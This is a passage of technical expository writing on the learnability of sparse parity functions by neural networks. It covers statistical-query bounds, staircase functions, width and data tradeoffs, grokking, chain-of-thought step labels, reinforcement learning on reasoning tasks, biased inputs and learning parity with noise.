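In the paper's experiments, fifteen network configurations learned reliably enough to count as robust. They include two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single units with a zigzag or sine activation, and networks that multiply k weighted sums. Each was trained on parities over 2, 3 or 4 of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of initial weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. A fifth is a lenient standard, but nearly all runs succeeded when the batches were large enough. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, worked under fewer conditions, as it needed the Adam optimiser and batches of at least 16.

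In further runs with up to 40 bits and k up to 8, the median training time on small problems grew like d^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. The SQ bound predicts this form. When d was larger and the learning rate stayed constant, the exponent increased, so the experiments support scaling near the SQ limit only at small sizes. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift while the signal is still accumulating, so that successive batches no longer measure the same gradient.

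Several observations contradict the idea that stochastic gradient descent finds the right bits by wandering at random. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times even when they were trained on different examples. A random search would also be r times as fast with r times as many units, but the training time levelled off as the width increased to three million units.

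To make the progress visible, they plotted the largest change in any weight since the start of training. If the gradient were pure noise, each weight would follow a random walk and this quantity would grow like the square root of the number of steps. A relevant weight also has a steady drift, which grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually dominates. The measure rose steadily while the loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it followed a clearly different course when the labels were random. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. The flat stretch doesn't always occur, since networks of 1,000 units with activation z^k improved gradually from the start.

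One of these networks, with 100 ReLU units, still found a parity of 3 bits among 50 when 49 per cent of the labels were flipped. Flipping that many labels reduces the average signal to a fiftieth of its size, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Because the networks can learn from such noisy labels, they cannot be imitating Gaussian elimination.

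A last experiment shows that the signal can depend on several layers at once. If the activation is z², the first hidden layer can only combine bits in pairs. Its outputs are uncorrelated with a parity over four bits, so training that layer alone gives a gradient of exactly zero. A second such layer can combine the pairs, and training both together reached perfect accuracy within 20,000 steps in all ten runs, with as many as 30 inputs and only two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

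### From d^(k+1) examples to d^(k−1)

Barak and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network of fixed width learns any parity over an even number k of bits if its weights start at suitable values of ±1. Their proof uses batches of about d^k examples and d^(k+1) examples in total. The Fourier gap suggests that d^(k−1) should be enough, and later papers eliminated most of the difference.

The smallest interesting case is the parity of two of the d input bits, also called XOR. Kernel methods, which learn only how to combine fixed features, need about d² examples for it. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent needs only about d examples, up to a power of log d. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, both layers train together on the logistic loss, and every batch contains new examples.

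Training starts near a saddle point. While the outputs are small, the loss is almost linear in them, so each hidden unit evolves nearly independently. In many units, the weight component along the right combination of the two bits grows exponentially. The second phase begins once these components dominate. A unit with a strong signal develops a larger output weight, which makes its first-layer weights grow faster, so a small fraction of units with strong signals can come to dominate the network. If the output weights were equal and fixed, the other components might grow at a comparable rate.

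The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large d. According to a later comparison, reaching error ε requires d to be at least exponential in a power of 1/ε. The result also depends on there being no predictive feature that is easier to learn than the XOR of the two bits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a feature that correlates weakly with the label and proves that, at the number of examples that suffices for XOR alone, the network relies mainly on that feature.

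For general k, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that sign SGD can learn a k-bit parity from d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Sign SGD moves each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient, and ignores gradients below a threshold. The hidden units use the activation z^k, their weights start at ±1, and their output weights are fixed at ±1.

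The choice of activation makes the signal easy to calculate. For a unit with output weight a, the average push on weight i is

a · k · E_x[h(x) x_i (w·x)^(k−1)].

If bit i is irrelevant, h(x)x_i is a parity over k + 1 bits, and a polynomial of degree k − 1 has no correlation with it, so the average push is exactly zero. If bit i is relevant, the push is k! times a times the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. In half of the units, a equals the product of all k relevant weights, and the push then has the same sign as w_i itself. These units keep their relevant weights, while weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights at each step, removes the irrelevant ones. About log d steps are enough. For k = 2, the four possible kinds of surviving unit add up to

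2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂,

which has the sign of the parity.

The irrelevant inputs make the gradient for a weight on a single example of order d^((k−1)/2), so a batch needs about d^(k−1) examples to reveal an average of fixed size. Each example provides one gradient entry for each of the d weights in a unit. Counting each entry as a query gives a total of about d^k, which matches the statistical query (SQ) bound. The network has to be designed for the task, with the right exponent in its activation, so the designer has to know k.

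### Staircase functions

A lone parity is hard because nothing in the labels reveals one relevant bit before the others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that involve the same three bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function, but a network trained by gradient descent can learn the second, a staircase function, from a number of examples proportional to d.

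The first term of the staircase correlates with x₁, so the weights on x₁ start growing immediately. The signal for the weights on x₂ comes from the second term. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂ leaves x₁, and the hidden units already respond strongly to x₁, so this correlation is now large. Once the weights on x₂ have grown, the third term provides a large signal for the weights on x₃ in the same way. A network trained on the parity alone has to find all three bits from a signal that stays tiny until the weights on all three grow together.

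A target function has the merged-staircase property if it is a weighted sum of parities that can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit to those before it. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property because the single-bit terms introduce all four bits one at a time. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lacks it because x₁x₂x₃ adds two new bits even after x₁. For very wide two-layer networks whose output is an average over the hidden units, Abbe and colleagues prove that a target must have the property to be learnable from a number of examples proportional to d. The property is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions only for targets whose coefficients happen to cancel in a special way.

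In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended the idea to targets whose parities can add several new bits at once. They define the leap of a target as the largest number of new bits that any of its parities adds, when the parities are ordered to make this number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1, and a lone parity over k bits has leap k. They conjecture that a fully connected network with rotationally symmetric initial weights, trained on one new example per step, needs on the order of d^(leap − 1) steps, or d if the leap is 1, up to logarithmic factors. For a lone parity over k ≥ 2 bits, this gives d^(k−1) steps.

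The table applies their rates to a target that includes the parity over 6 of 100 bits, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Steps of gradient descent | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| The full staircase from x₁ to x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 10^12 |

In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units learned a sum of four parities, over the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of d = 100 input bits. The loss fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network found the first bit after roughly d steps, the next two groups of four bits after about d³ steps each, and the last five bits after about d⁴. By the same rule, learning the 14-bit parity alone would take d^13, or 10^26, steps.

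The conjecture's upper bound has firmer support than its lower bound. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the upper bound for Gaussian inputs, with the two layers trained one after the other and the weights kept within bounds. Their lower bound for bits applies to a different learner, which receives only noisy correlations between the labels and functions of the input and needs about d^leap queries. This bound does not strictly apply to stochastic gradient descent, but ordinary networks seem to behave as if it did, which Abbe and colleagues find intriguing.

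The conjecture also assumes uniform inputs and a fixed number of relevant bits. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), for example, reports that with clustered inputs the number of examples needed hardly depends on d once d is large. When many bits are relevant, a network that has found them must still learn how the target depends on them. Single-bit terms may let the network identify the relevant bits, but the target may also contain a parity over a large share of them, which an ordinary network has to fit just as it would a full parity.

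### Width, data, time and luck

All of these rates assume fresh examples in every step. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, asked what happens when the dataset is fixed and small. They first restate the SQ bound as a budget. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the error in each gradient entry and δ the chance of success. If

rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ · (d choose k),

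then for some parity the first T steps are independent of the target, with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, so a shortage of one resource can be made up with another. Consider parities over 10 of 100 bits, a network with 100,000 weights and gradients accurate to 0.01. An even chance of learning the hardest such parity takes more than 4,300 steps, while a one-in-a-hundred chance might take only about 87. For 3 of 50 bits the bound excludes nothing, since the network's weights alone outnumber the candidates.

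To show that networks can make these exchanges, Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest 0. The unit then computes a majority over those s inputs. If they include all k relevant bits, the Fourier gap is that of an s-bit majority, which is much larger than that of a d-bit majority.

In the same example of 4 relevant bits among 51, a pool of 11 bits contains all four with probability 1 in 757. A lucky unit with such a pool has relevant gradient entries of 0.014 instead of 0.0011, so reducing sampling noise to the size of those entries takes about 2,700 examples instead of 380,000. A network with a few thousand units will almost certainly contain a lucky one. Extra width therefore works as a parallel search for lucky units, which the authors compare to winning lottery tickets.

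About 200,000 training runs supported this. The networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden units, and the datasets had 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps, although classical bounds based on a model's capacity predict that larger networks generalise worse. Starting each unit with two nonzero weights worked best. These findings are compatible with the levelling-off that Barak and colleagues saw at large widths, because those networks had unlimited examples and could not benefit from needing fewer. On 16 real tabular classification tasks, wide networks with sparse initial weights sometimes outperformed carefully tuned random forests, though the paper describes these tests as preliminary.

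Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, refine the idea of width itself. A thousand units that compute nearly the same function are no more use for the search than one. Singh and colleagues therefore count a network's effective width, the number of independent functions whose combinations approximate all of its hidden units to a given accuracy. They consider learners that leave the first layer unchanged when every gradient entry comes back as zero. For an error of τ in each entry, the effective width at which a parity over k bits first becomes detectable is of order d^(k−1)τ², up to logarithms. (This count treats units as equal if they differ only in the signs of their weights, which do not affect the size of the signal.)

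Since N examples give an error of about 1/√N, the product of effective width and number of examples has to be about d^(k−1). For 3 relevant bits among 100, the product is 10,000, which could be 10 independent units and 1,000 examples, or 50 units and 200 examples, ignoring constant factors. About k units are enough to represent a known parity, whatever the value of d, so learning a parity can require a much larger network than representing it.

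Their matching construction also uses pools, but it needs about (d/s)^(k−1) units instead of the earlier (d/s)^k, because the gradient for a relevant bit is already large if the pool contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. The table compares the proven results for a parity over 4 of d bits, omitting logarithmic factors unless the whole bound is logarithmic.

| Result | Examples | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
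| Barak and colleagues | d⁵ | Fixed number |
| Kou and colleagues | d³ | Fixed number |
| Edelman and colleagues, small pools | d² | d⁴ |
| Singh and colleagues, large pools | d³ | Fixed number |
| Singh and colleagues, smallest pools | log d | d³ |

The last two rows are less directly about training than the others. They show that the initial gradients contain enough information that an update rule designed to identify the parity can do so in a single round.

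### Grokking on a small dataset

With a fixed dataset, a network can also memorise the labels before it finds the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units on datasets of different sizes. With plenty of data, accuracy on new inputs rose together with training accuracy, and with too little it never rose. With intermediate amounts, the network generalised only long after it had fitted the training examples, a delay called grokking that also occurs with modular multiplication. Weight decay widened the range of dataset sizes at which the network eventually generalised, but too much of it made training fail. Edelman and colleagues found the longest delays with the smallest datasets that still allowed the network to generalise. In some narrow networks, enlarging the dataset beyond that size at first made success less likely.

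Singh and colleagues' count suggests that the untrained hidden units can easily fit the labels once the effective width exceeds the number of examples. Something other than the difficulty of memorising then has to lead the network to the parity. If the effective width is well below the number of examples, these units can fit the labels only with enormous output weights, which delays memorisation while the search for the parity continues.

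Other work tries to explain the delay by the different speeds at which parts of a network learn. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates the hidden representation from the output layer that uses it, and one of its test tasks is a parity over 3 of 40 bits. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* attributes the delay to each layer's gradient matrix, in which some directions are far stronger than others. Its method keeps the directions but makes them equally strong.

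The paper's theory concerns a linear model with one feature of variance 1 and another of small variance v. Ordinary gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error in the weak direction by 1 − ηv at each step. When the initial weights are large, the delay is of order 1/(ηv), or 10,000 steps for η = 0.1 and v = 0.001. If both features have variance 1, the factor is 1 − η, so the error falls by a tenth at each step for η = 0.1. On sparse parities, the method generalised much sooner than ordinary gradient descent in all three of the paper's settings, each with between 79,800 and 230,300 candidates.

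These settings are small enough that the data contain a usable signal from the start. Equalising the directions strengthens sampling noise along with the signal, and the SQ bounds hold however the learner processes its approximate gradients. The method can therefore remove a delay caused by uneven speeds, but it can't reduce the number of queries below d^k when the gradients are no more accurate than those bounds assume.

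## What extra help makes a parity learnable?

The statistical query (SQ) bounds for parities assume uniform inputs and labels that give only the final parity. Labeling the intermediate steps as well, or choosing the inputs differently, makes a parity easier to learn.

### Labels for the parts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used images to test the effect of extra labels. Each 28 × 28 pixel image showed a straight line of random length, position and angle. Its label was +1 if the line sloped upwards and −1 if downwards. An input consisted of k images, and the target was the product of their labels, which is a parity over the slopes.

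A convolutional network gave each image a score, and a second network, similar to the one in the parity experiment, combined the k scores. End-to-end training used only the whole tuple's label. The alternative, decomposition, also trained the first network on each image's label.

End-to-end training worked for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 iterations. Decomposition found a good solution within 2,500 iterations at every length k tested. Each half of the task is easy, so the difficulty comes from learning both halves from a single label.

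To see how this happens, suppose the second network just multiplies the scores of the k images, and let c be the average product of an image's score and its label. The images are independent, so the network's output has correlation c^k with the target, and the gradient of this correlation is kc^(k−1) times the gradient of c. If c = 0.01 at the start, the factor kc^(k−1) is 1 for a single image, 0.02 for two and 0.0003 for three. Labels for the individual images provide the gradient of c without this factor.

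Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound for any network in an idealised version of the task. Each image is a standard Gaussian vector x with d coordinates, and its label is the sign of u·x for an unknown unit vector u. The gradient variance over random u is then at most

G² · O(√(k log d / d))^k.

The proof uses the bound for nearly orthogonal classes. For a single image, the targets with directions u and v have correlation at most |u·v|. Correlations multiply across independent images, so for k images the correlation is at most |u·v|^k. There are d^k directions whose pairwise inner products are all at most of order √(k log d / d), which gives the bound for those directions. A random rotation extends the bound to all directions, as in Shamir's proof.

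With 784 pixels and k = 3, the base of the power is about 0.16, ignoring the constant. The paper's discussion of the theorem gives the base as k log(d)/√d, or 0.71, which does not match the proof. The bound falls only from 0.017 to 0.004 between k = 2 and k = 3, so it does not explain why training broke down at exactly that point.

They therefore also measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients at the initial weights, in the last layer of the image network. The signal is the squared length of E_x[h(x)g(x)], the part of the gradient that depends on the target, and the noise is the variance of h(x)g(x) across examples. In end-to-end training, the ratio was extremely small from k = 3 onwards, so sampling noise and rounding could hide the signal completely. Gülçehre and Bengio had earlier reported a similar experiment and blamed local minima, but these measurements point to weak and noisy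 gradients instead.

Even with labelled images, the second network still has to learn a parity over k bits, which ordinary training can do only when k is small. For longer parities, it also needs labels for parts of the parity.

### Dividing a parity into steps

We can compute a parity over x₁, …, x_k one bit at a time, with y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃ and so on, or we can multiply the bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one value is left. Either way, each step multiplies only two earlier values, so a learner that receives a label for each step has to learn k − 1 two-bit parities instead of one k-bit parity.

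With 100 input bits, the first step has 4,950 candidate pairs. For a parity over 50 bits, the last step has only about 11,000, counting pairs that include earlier results, while the whole parity has 10^29 candidate sets of 50 bits. The gradient-variance bound allows a typical signal of up to G/70 for the first step, but only G/(3 × 10^14) for the whole parity.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved a version of this idea for recurrent networks. The target is a parity over an unknown half of the d input bits. Each training sequence contains the input followed by all the partial parities, which are combined in pairs up a tree. During training, the network receives the correct results of the earlier steps when it predicts the next one (teacher forcing), but in use it must work from its own earlier results.

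Its mistakes can then spread, but only to a limited extent. If the network gets every step right when given the correct earlier results, it also gets every step right on its own, so the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 256 input bits there are 127 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 at each step gives a final error rate of at most 1.3 per cent.

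With labels for the steps, stochastic gradient descent learns the parity with a network size, number of examples and number of updates all polynomial in d. The proof's measure of a task's difficulty grows exponentially with the number of earlier values each step depends on, which is two with the extra labels and d/2 without them. Wies and colleagues contrast the polynomial result with the exponential lower bound for full gradient descent without the labels.

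They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. With 32 bits, the transformer learned the parity easily when it had labels for the intermediate steps, but without them it learned nothing in over two million training steps.

The theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data include the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from the final labels alone. The extra labels provide a great deal of help, because whoever writes them for a parity must already know which bits are relevant. The number of step labels in the theorem also grows in proportion to d, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

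### How attention finds the right pair

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, and its proof shows how the gradient identifies the two values that each step needs. The transformer computes a weighted average z of all earlier values, and training adjusts the weights, called attention. A fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1, then turns z into a prediction. If all the attention is split equally between two bits a and b, z = (a + b)/2 and the prediction is ab.

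At the start, attention is spread evenly, so with 64 input bits the first step has z = (x₁ + … + x₆₄)/64. Suppose the label for this step is y = x₁x₂. The signal for moving attention to position j comes from the average of y·x_j·z. For j = 1, the product is x₂z, which averages 1/64 because z contains x₂/64. For an irrelevant position, the average is zero. With 100,000 examples, the sampling noise in this average is about 0.0004, a fortieth of the signal.

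One large gradient step therefore moves the attention to the two correct positions. Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier values, so the model can learn all the steps at once. The theorem guarantees success after a single update if d is large enough and the number of examples grows slightly faster than d².

The paper also gives a lower bound for training without the step labels, but this bound is modest unless the number of examples is exponential in d. With d^(11+ε) examples, a learner whose gradients are equally accurate needs more than about d^(ε/4) queries. For d = 100 and ε = 1, that is about three queries.

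Without teacher forcing, the transformer learns from the step labels but must use its own earlier results, and wrong results early in the chain spoil the gradients for later steps. The paper fixes this by blocking each level of the tree until the level below has learned its task. An untrained step outputs nearly −1 on every input, so the network can detect one by running it on extra random, unlabeled inputs. With this filter, and with weights rounded to whole numbers, the transformer learns a parity over k bits in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits.

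Experiments with 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples agreed with the theory. For a parity over 32 bits, training on the final label alone stalled almost immediately, and adding layers did not help. Training on the step labels without teacher forcing or the filter improved some steps but never the final answer. Adding either one solved the task. With the filter, the loss dropped suddenly several times as the network learned each level. The function φ already has the two-bit parity built in, and the network has a reserved position for every step, so these experiments mainly test whether training finds the right pairs.

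### Steps without labels

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* that giving a transformer room to write its own intermediate steps is not enough by itself. They measure a task by its globality, the smallest number of input symbols that, together with how often each symbol occurs in the input, give a usable amount of information about the label. For a parity over k bits, with k at most d/2, any k − 1 bits reveal nothing, so the globality is k. Each of the running products y₁, y₂, … depends on at most two earlier symbols, so the globality falls to 2 if the transformer also learns these products.

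They conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They also conjecture that this remains true if the transformer can write intermediate symbols but receives no labels for them. Under certain assumptions, they prove the negative part of both conjectures for the related task of deciding whether three marked points in a graph lie on one long cycle or on three separate ones.

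The format of the steps also affects how well the transformer handles inputs longer than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues use an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new step depends only on the question and the latest result, so the transformer learns a single rule and repeats it. After training on parities of up to 30 bits, with random spaces between the bits, it generalised to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed. They report that an earlier method extended only about 10 bits beyond its training length.

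### When few examples show the steps

Real training text rarely shows every step of a calculation. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the full parity on 50 bits. A fraction p of the training sequences included all the running products after the input, while the rest included only the final parity. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict each next symbol, as language models do.

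The transformer soon solved the task by writing out the steps when p was 0.75. At p = 0.25, if it always chose the most likely next symbol, it still did no better than chance after 12.8 million training sequences. The threshold for p was about one third, which a short calculation explains.

A long answer, which has probability p, starts with x₁. A short answer is just the parity, which the transformer cannot predict, so it gives each value probability 1/2. The first symbol is therefore x₁ with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which makes x₁ always the most likely choice. After x₁, the answer continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). If p < 1/3, stopping is more likely, so the transformer outputs x₁ alone, which equals the parity half the time.

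If the transformer instead samples its answers at random, it writes a long, correct answer with probability p. It has therefore learned the steps but seldom uses them. Reinforcement learning can change this by rewarding correct answers. Long answers are correct every time and short ones only half the time, so the share of long answers among the correct ones is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

Each round of training on only the correct answers thus doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises the share of long answers from 25 per cent to 40 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the share starts at 1 per cent, passing the threshold takes six rounds.

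In the experiments, three reinforcement learning algorithms raised accuracy from chance to 100 per cent after comparatively few sequences, while the answers grew from 1 symbol to 50. One was unstable when it sampled very randomly and the reward depended only on the final answer. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that the method works for a chain of linear predictors whose inputs include products of pairs of bits. In the theorem, the reward depends on the whole written answer, including the steps. The total number of training steps is polynomial in d as long as p shrinks no faster than some power of 1/d.

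A shallow transformer can represent the full parity without writing any steps, by averaging all the bits and applying a small network to the result. Its failure to learn from short answers therefore comes from training rather than the model's size. With 11 or 12 bits, next-symbol prediction eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning. The failure at 50 bits seems to conflict with the conjecture about globality, since the number of ones in the input determines the full parity. But "efficiently" there allows any power of d, which may still be far too many steps at 50 bits.

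Reinforcement learning did not discover the steps in these experiments. When it began too early in training, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. In a similar test on multiplying seven-digit numbers, 10 per cent of the data included written steps. The transformer never learned from these long examples, so reinforcement learning could not succeed either.

### Revealing part of a solution

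*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* addresses the case where a model has not learned the steps and almost never finds a correct answer by chance. Its test task is a chain of parities. The input is L bits X₁, …, X_L, and the answer is L pairs (Y_i, Z_i). Each Y_i can be 0 or 1, but Z_i must be the parity of X_i, Y_i and Z_(i−1), with Z₀ = 0. A random answer is correct with probability 2^(−L), or one in 65,536 for the 16 pairs used in the experiment.

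The method shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. If the model's average reward on an example reaches a threshold, the method reveals less of that solution next time; otherwise it reveals more. When the model sees everything except the last pair, a guess is correct half the time, so the model is rewarded often. Once it has learned the last pair, it can work on the last two, and so on back to the beginning.

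The revealed beginning also makes the parity easier to identify. It has two correct endings, and flipping Y_L also flips Z_L, which turns one ending into the other. Y_L is therefore one of the three relevant bits, so only two are left to find. This reduces the number of examples needed from order L² to order L. The paper calls this argument simplified because it treats the parities as separate problems and ignores the details of the model.

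One experiment tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, with 1,024 training examples. Initial training on complete solutions taught the model the format of the answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning then never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. With partly revealed solutions, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method, which mixes solutions cut off at different points instead of adapting to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations.

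### Biased inputs

A different input distribution can also make a parity learnable, without extra labels. Suppose the input bits are still independent but have mean μ instead of 0. If μ = 0.9, for example, each bit is +1 with probability 95 per cent. The parity h over a set S of k bits has mean μ^k.

Multiplying h by x_i removes a relevant bit from the product or adds an irrelevant one, so E[x_i h] is μ^(k−1) for a relevant bit and μ^(k+1) for an irrelevant one. If x_i and h were unrelated, the average would be the product of their means, which is also μ^(k+1). The covariance of h with an irrelevant bit is therefore zero, and its covariance with a relevant bit is

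μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²).

When the inputs are independent ±1 bits with mean μ, the covariance between a parity of k bits and any one of those bits is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²). For k of at least 2, this covariance is zero when the inputs are uniform (μ = 0) and when the bits never vary (μ = 1). Between those values, it is largest at μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

| Relevant bits (k) | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.9 | Largest covariance |
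|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25, at μ = 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.074 | 0.074, at μ = 0.90 |
| 30 | 0 | 10^−9 | 0.009 | 0.025, at μ = 0.97 |

With suitably biased inputs, the covariance between each relevant bit and the label shrinks only about as fast as 1/k, where k is the number of relevant bits, so a learner can find these bits one at a time. For 10 relevant bits among 100, where each bit is ±1 with mean μ = 0.9, about 800 examples reduce the sampling noise in each covariance estimate to a fifth of a relevant bit's covariance. With uniform inputs, these covariances are zero, and there are 17 trillion candidate parities.

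Biased inputs are less useful for learning how the label depends on the relevant bits. With μ = 0.9, most examples have at most one −1 among the 10 relevant bits. About 6 in 100,000 have exactly five −1s, compared with about a quarter of uniform inputs. A network trained only on biased inputs may therefore find the relevant bits but still mislabel most uniform inputs.

This suggests a curriculum that starts with biased inputs and then moves to uniform ones. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* cites proofs by Cornacchia and Mossel and by Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi that training on a sequence of input distributions can be much faster than training on a mixture of them. The curriculum helps when easy examples are rare, but training on the mixture may be more efficient when they are common.

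Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied a mixture in which half of the examples are easy. In an easy example, all k relevant bits have the same value, +1 or −1, and the other bits are random. The rest are uniform. Since k is odd, the label of an easy example equals that shared value. Over the whole mixture, every relevant bit has correlation ½ with the label, and every irrelevant bit has correlation zero.

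The network has one hidden layer and trains with the hinge loss. The first gradient step has size 1 and includes a weight penalty that exactly cancels the initial hidden weights, leaving only the gradient. In a fraction of the units, the new weights are nearly equal on the relevant bits and close to zero elsewhere, so these units respond to the sum of those bits. Different units have different slopes, and later steps combine the units into a function that alternates with the number of ones among the relevant bits. The network can then label the uniform examples too, although they contributed almost nothing to finding the relevant bits.

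Models with fixed features cannot do this efficiently. Daniely and Malach prove that if k is at most d/16, any N features with values between −1 and 1, combined with output weights of norm at most B, leave a loss of at least

½ − √N·B/(√2·2^k)

for some choice of the relevant bits. With 50 relevant bits, a million features and B = 1,000, the loss is at least ½ minus a billionth. A model that solves the easy examples and outputs zero on the uniform ones already achieves ½.

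The guarantee for the neural network applies only to enormous inputs. The error bound is small only if the number of hidden units exceeds about k^16 and the number of input bits exceeds about k^34, ignoring constants. For k = 7, that is 3 × 10^13 units and 5 × 10^28 bits.

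## Are these functions hard for other algorithms too?

The lower bounds for gradient descent and for statistical queries (SQ) do not apply to algorithms that examine individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination. For both parities and high-frequency waves, whether such algorithms succeed depends on how accurate the labels are.

### Parities with some wrong labels

In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong with a fixed probability ν below ½, independently of the others, and the learner has to find the hidden string v. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes this as a system of linear equations modulo 2, each true with probability 1 − ν.

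Gaussian elimination fails on this problem because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. A sum of s labels is correct if an even number of them are wrong, which has probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ν)^s.

With 100 bits, elimination typically computes each bit of v as a sum of about 50 labels. This sum is correct 68 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, but only 50.0007 per cent of the time if 10 per cent are wrong.

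A learner could instead pick 100 examples at random, solve their equations and test the solution on other examples. It would repeat this until it found a set with no errors. When 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, about one set in 38,000 has no wrong labels, so a computer finds v quickly. With 1,000 bits, the chance falls to 2 × 10^−46. The method therefore works for short inputs when the noise rate is low, but at any constant noise rate it becomes impractical as d grows.

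With 100 bits and 10 per cent noise, 300 examples are almost certainly enough to identify v, because the correct parity disagrees with about 30 labels and every other parity disagrees with far more. The difficulty is finding v, since an exhaustive search means testing 2^100 candidates.

### Adding fewer examples together

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give the best-known improvement on exhaustive search in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Their algorithm also adds examples together, but it starts with so many that it needs only a few in each sum.

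The algorithm divides the d input bits into a blocks of b bits and draws a·2^b examples. It then groups the examples by their last block. Within each group, it picks one example, adds it to each of the others modulo 2, and then discards it. Two identical blocks add up to zero modulo 2, so the last block of every remaining example is zero. Each round discards at most 2^b examples, one per group. After a − 1 rounds, one for each block except the first, at least 2^b examples remain, and they are zero outside the first block.

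One of these is the input 100…0 with a probability of about 63 per cent, and the correct label for that input is the first bit of v. Each remaining example is the sum of 2^(a−1) original ones, so its label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The algorithm therefore repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote. It finds the other bits in the same way after shifting the positions.

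For 100 bits in four blocks of 25, one round of this procedure starts with 134 million examples and produces sums of 8 labels instead of 50. With 10 per cent noise, each sum is correct 58 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over a few hundred sums is enough to determine each bit.

Using more blocks reduces the number of examples needed per run but makes the sums longer, and the advantage over guessing shrinks extremely fast as the sums grow. Blum and colleagues balance the two by using about ½ log₂ d blocks, which gives a running time of 2^(O(d/log d)) and requires about as many examples. This is less than 2^d, but not by much. For 1,000 bits, each block has about 200 bits, so a single run would need more than 2^200 examples.

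With this algorithm, Blum and colleagues also gave the first example of a class that is learnable from noisy labels but not from statistical queries. The class consists of parities that involve only the first k bits, with k around log d · log log d. The algorithm learns them in time polynomial in d, whereas SQ algorithms need more than polynomially many queries. The example showed that a learner can tolerate noise without working with averages of single examples.

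### Cosine waves with noisy labels

For high-frequency functions, the corresponding result is by Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels are

cos(2π w*·x) + error,

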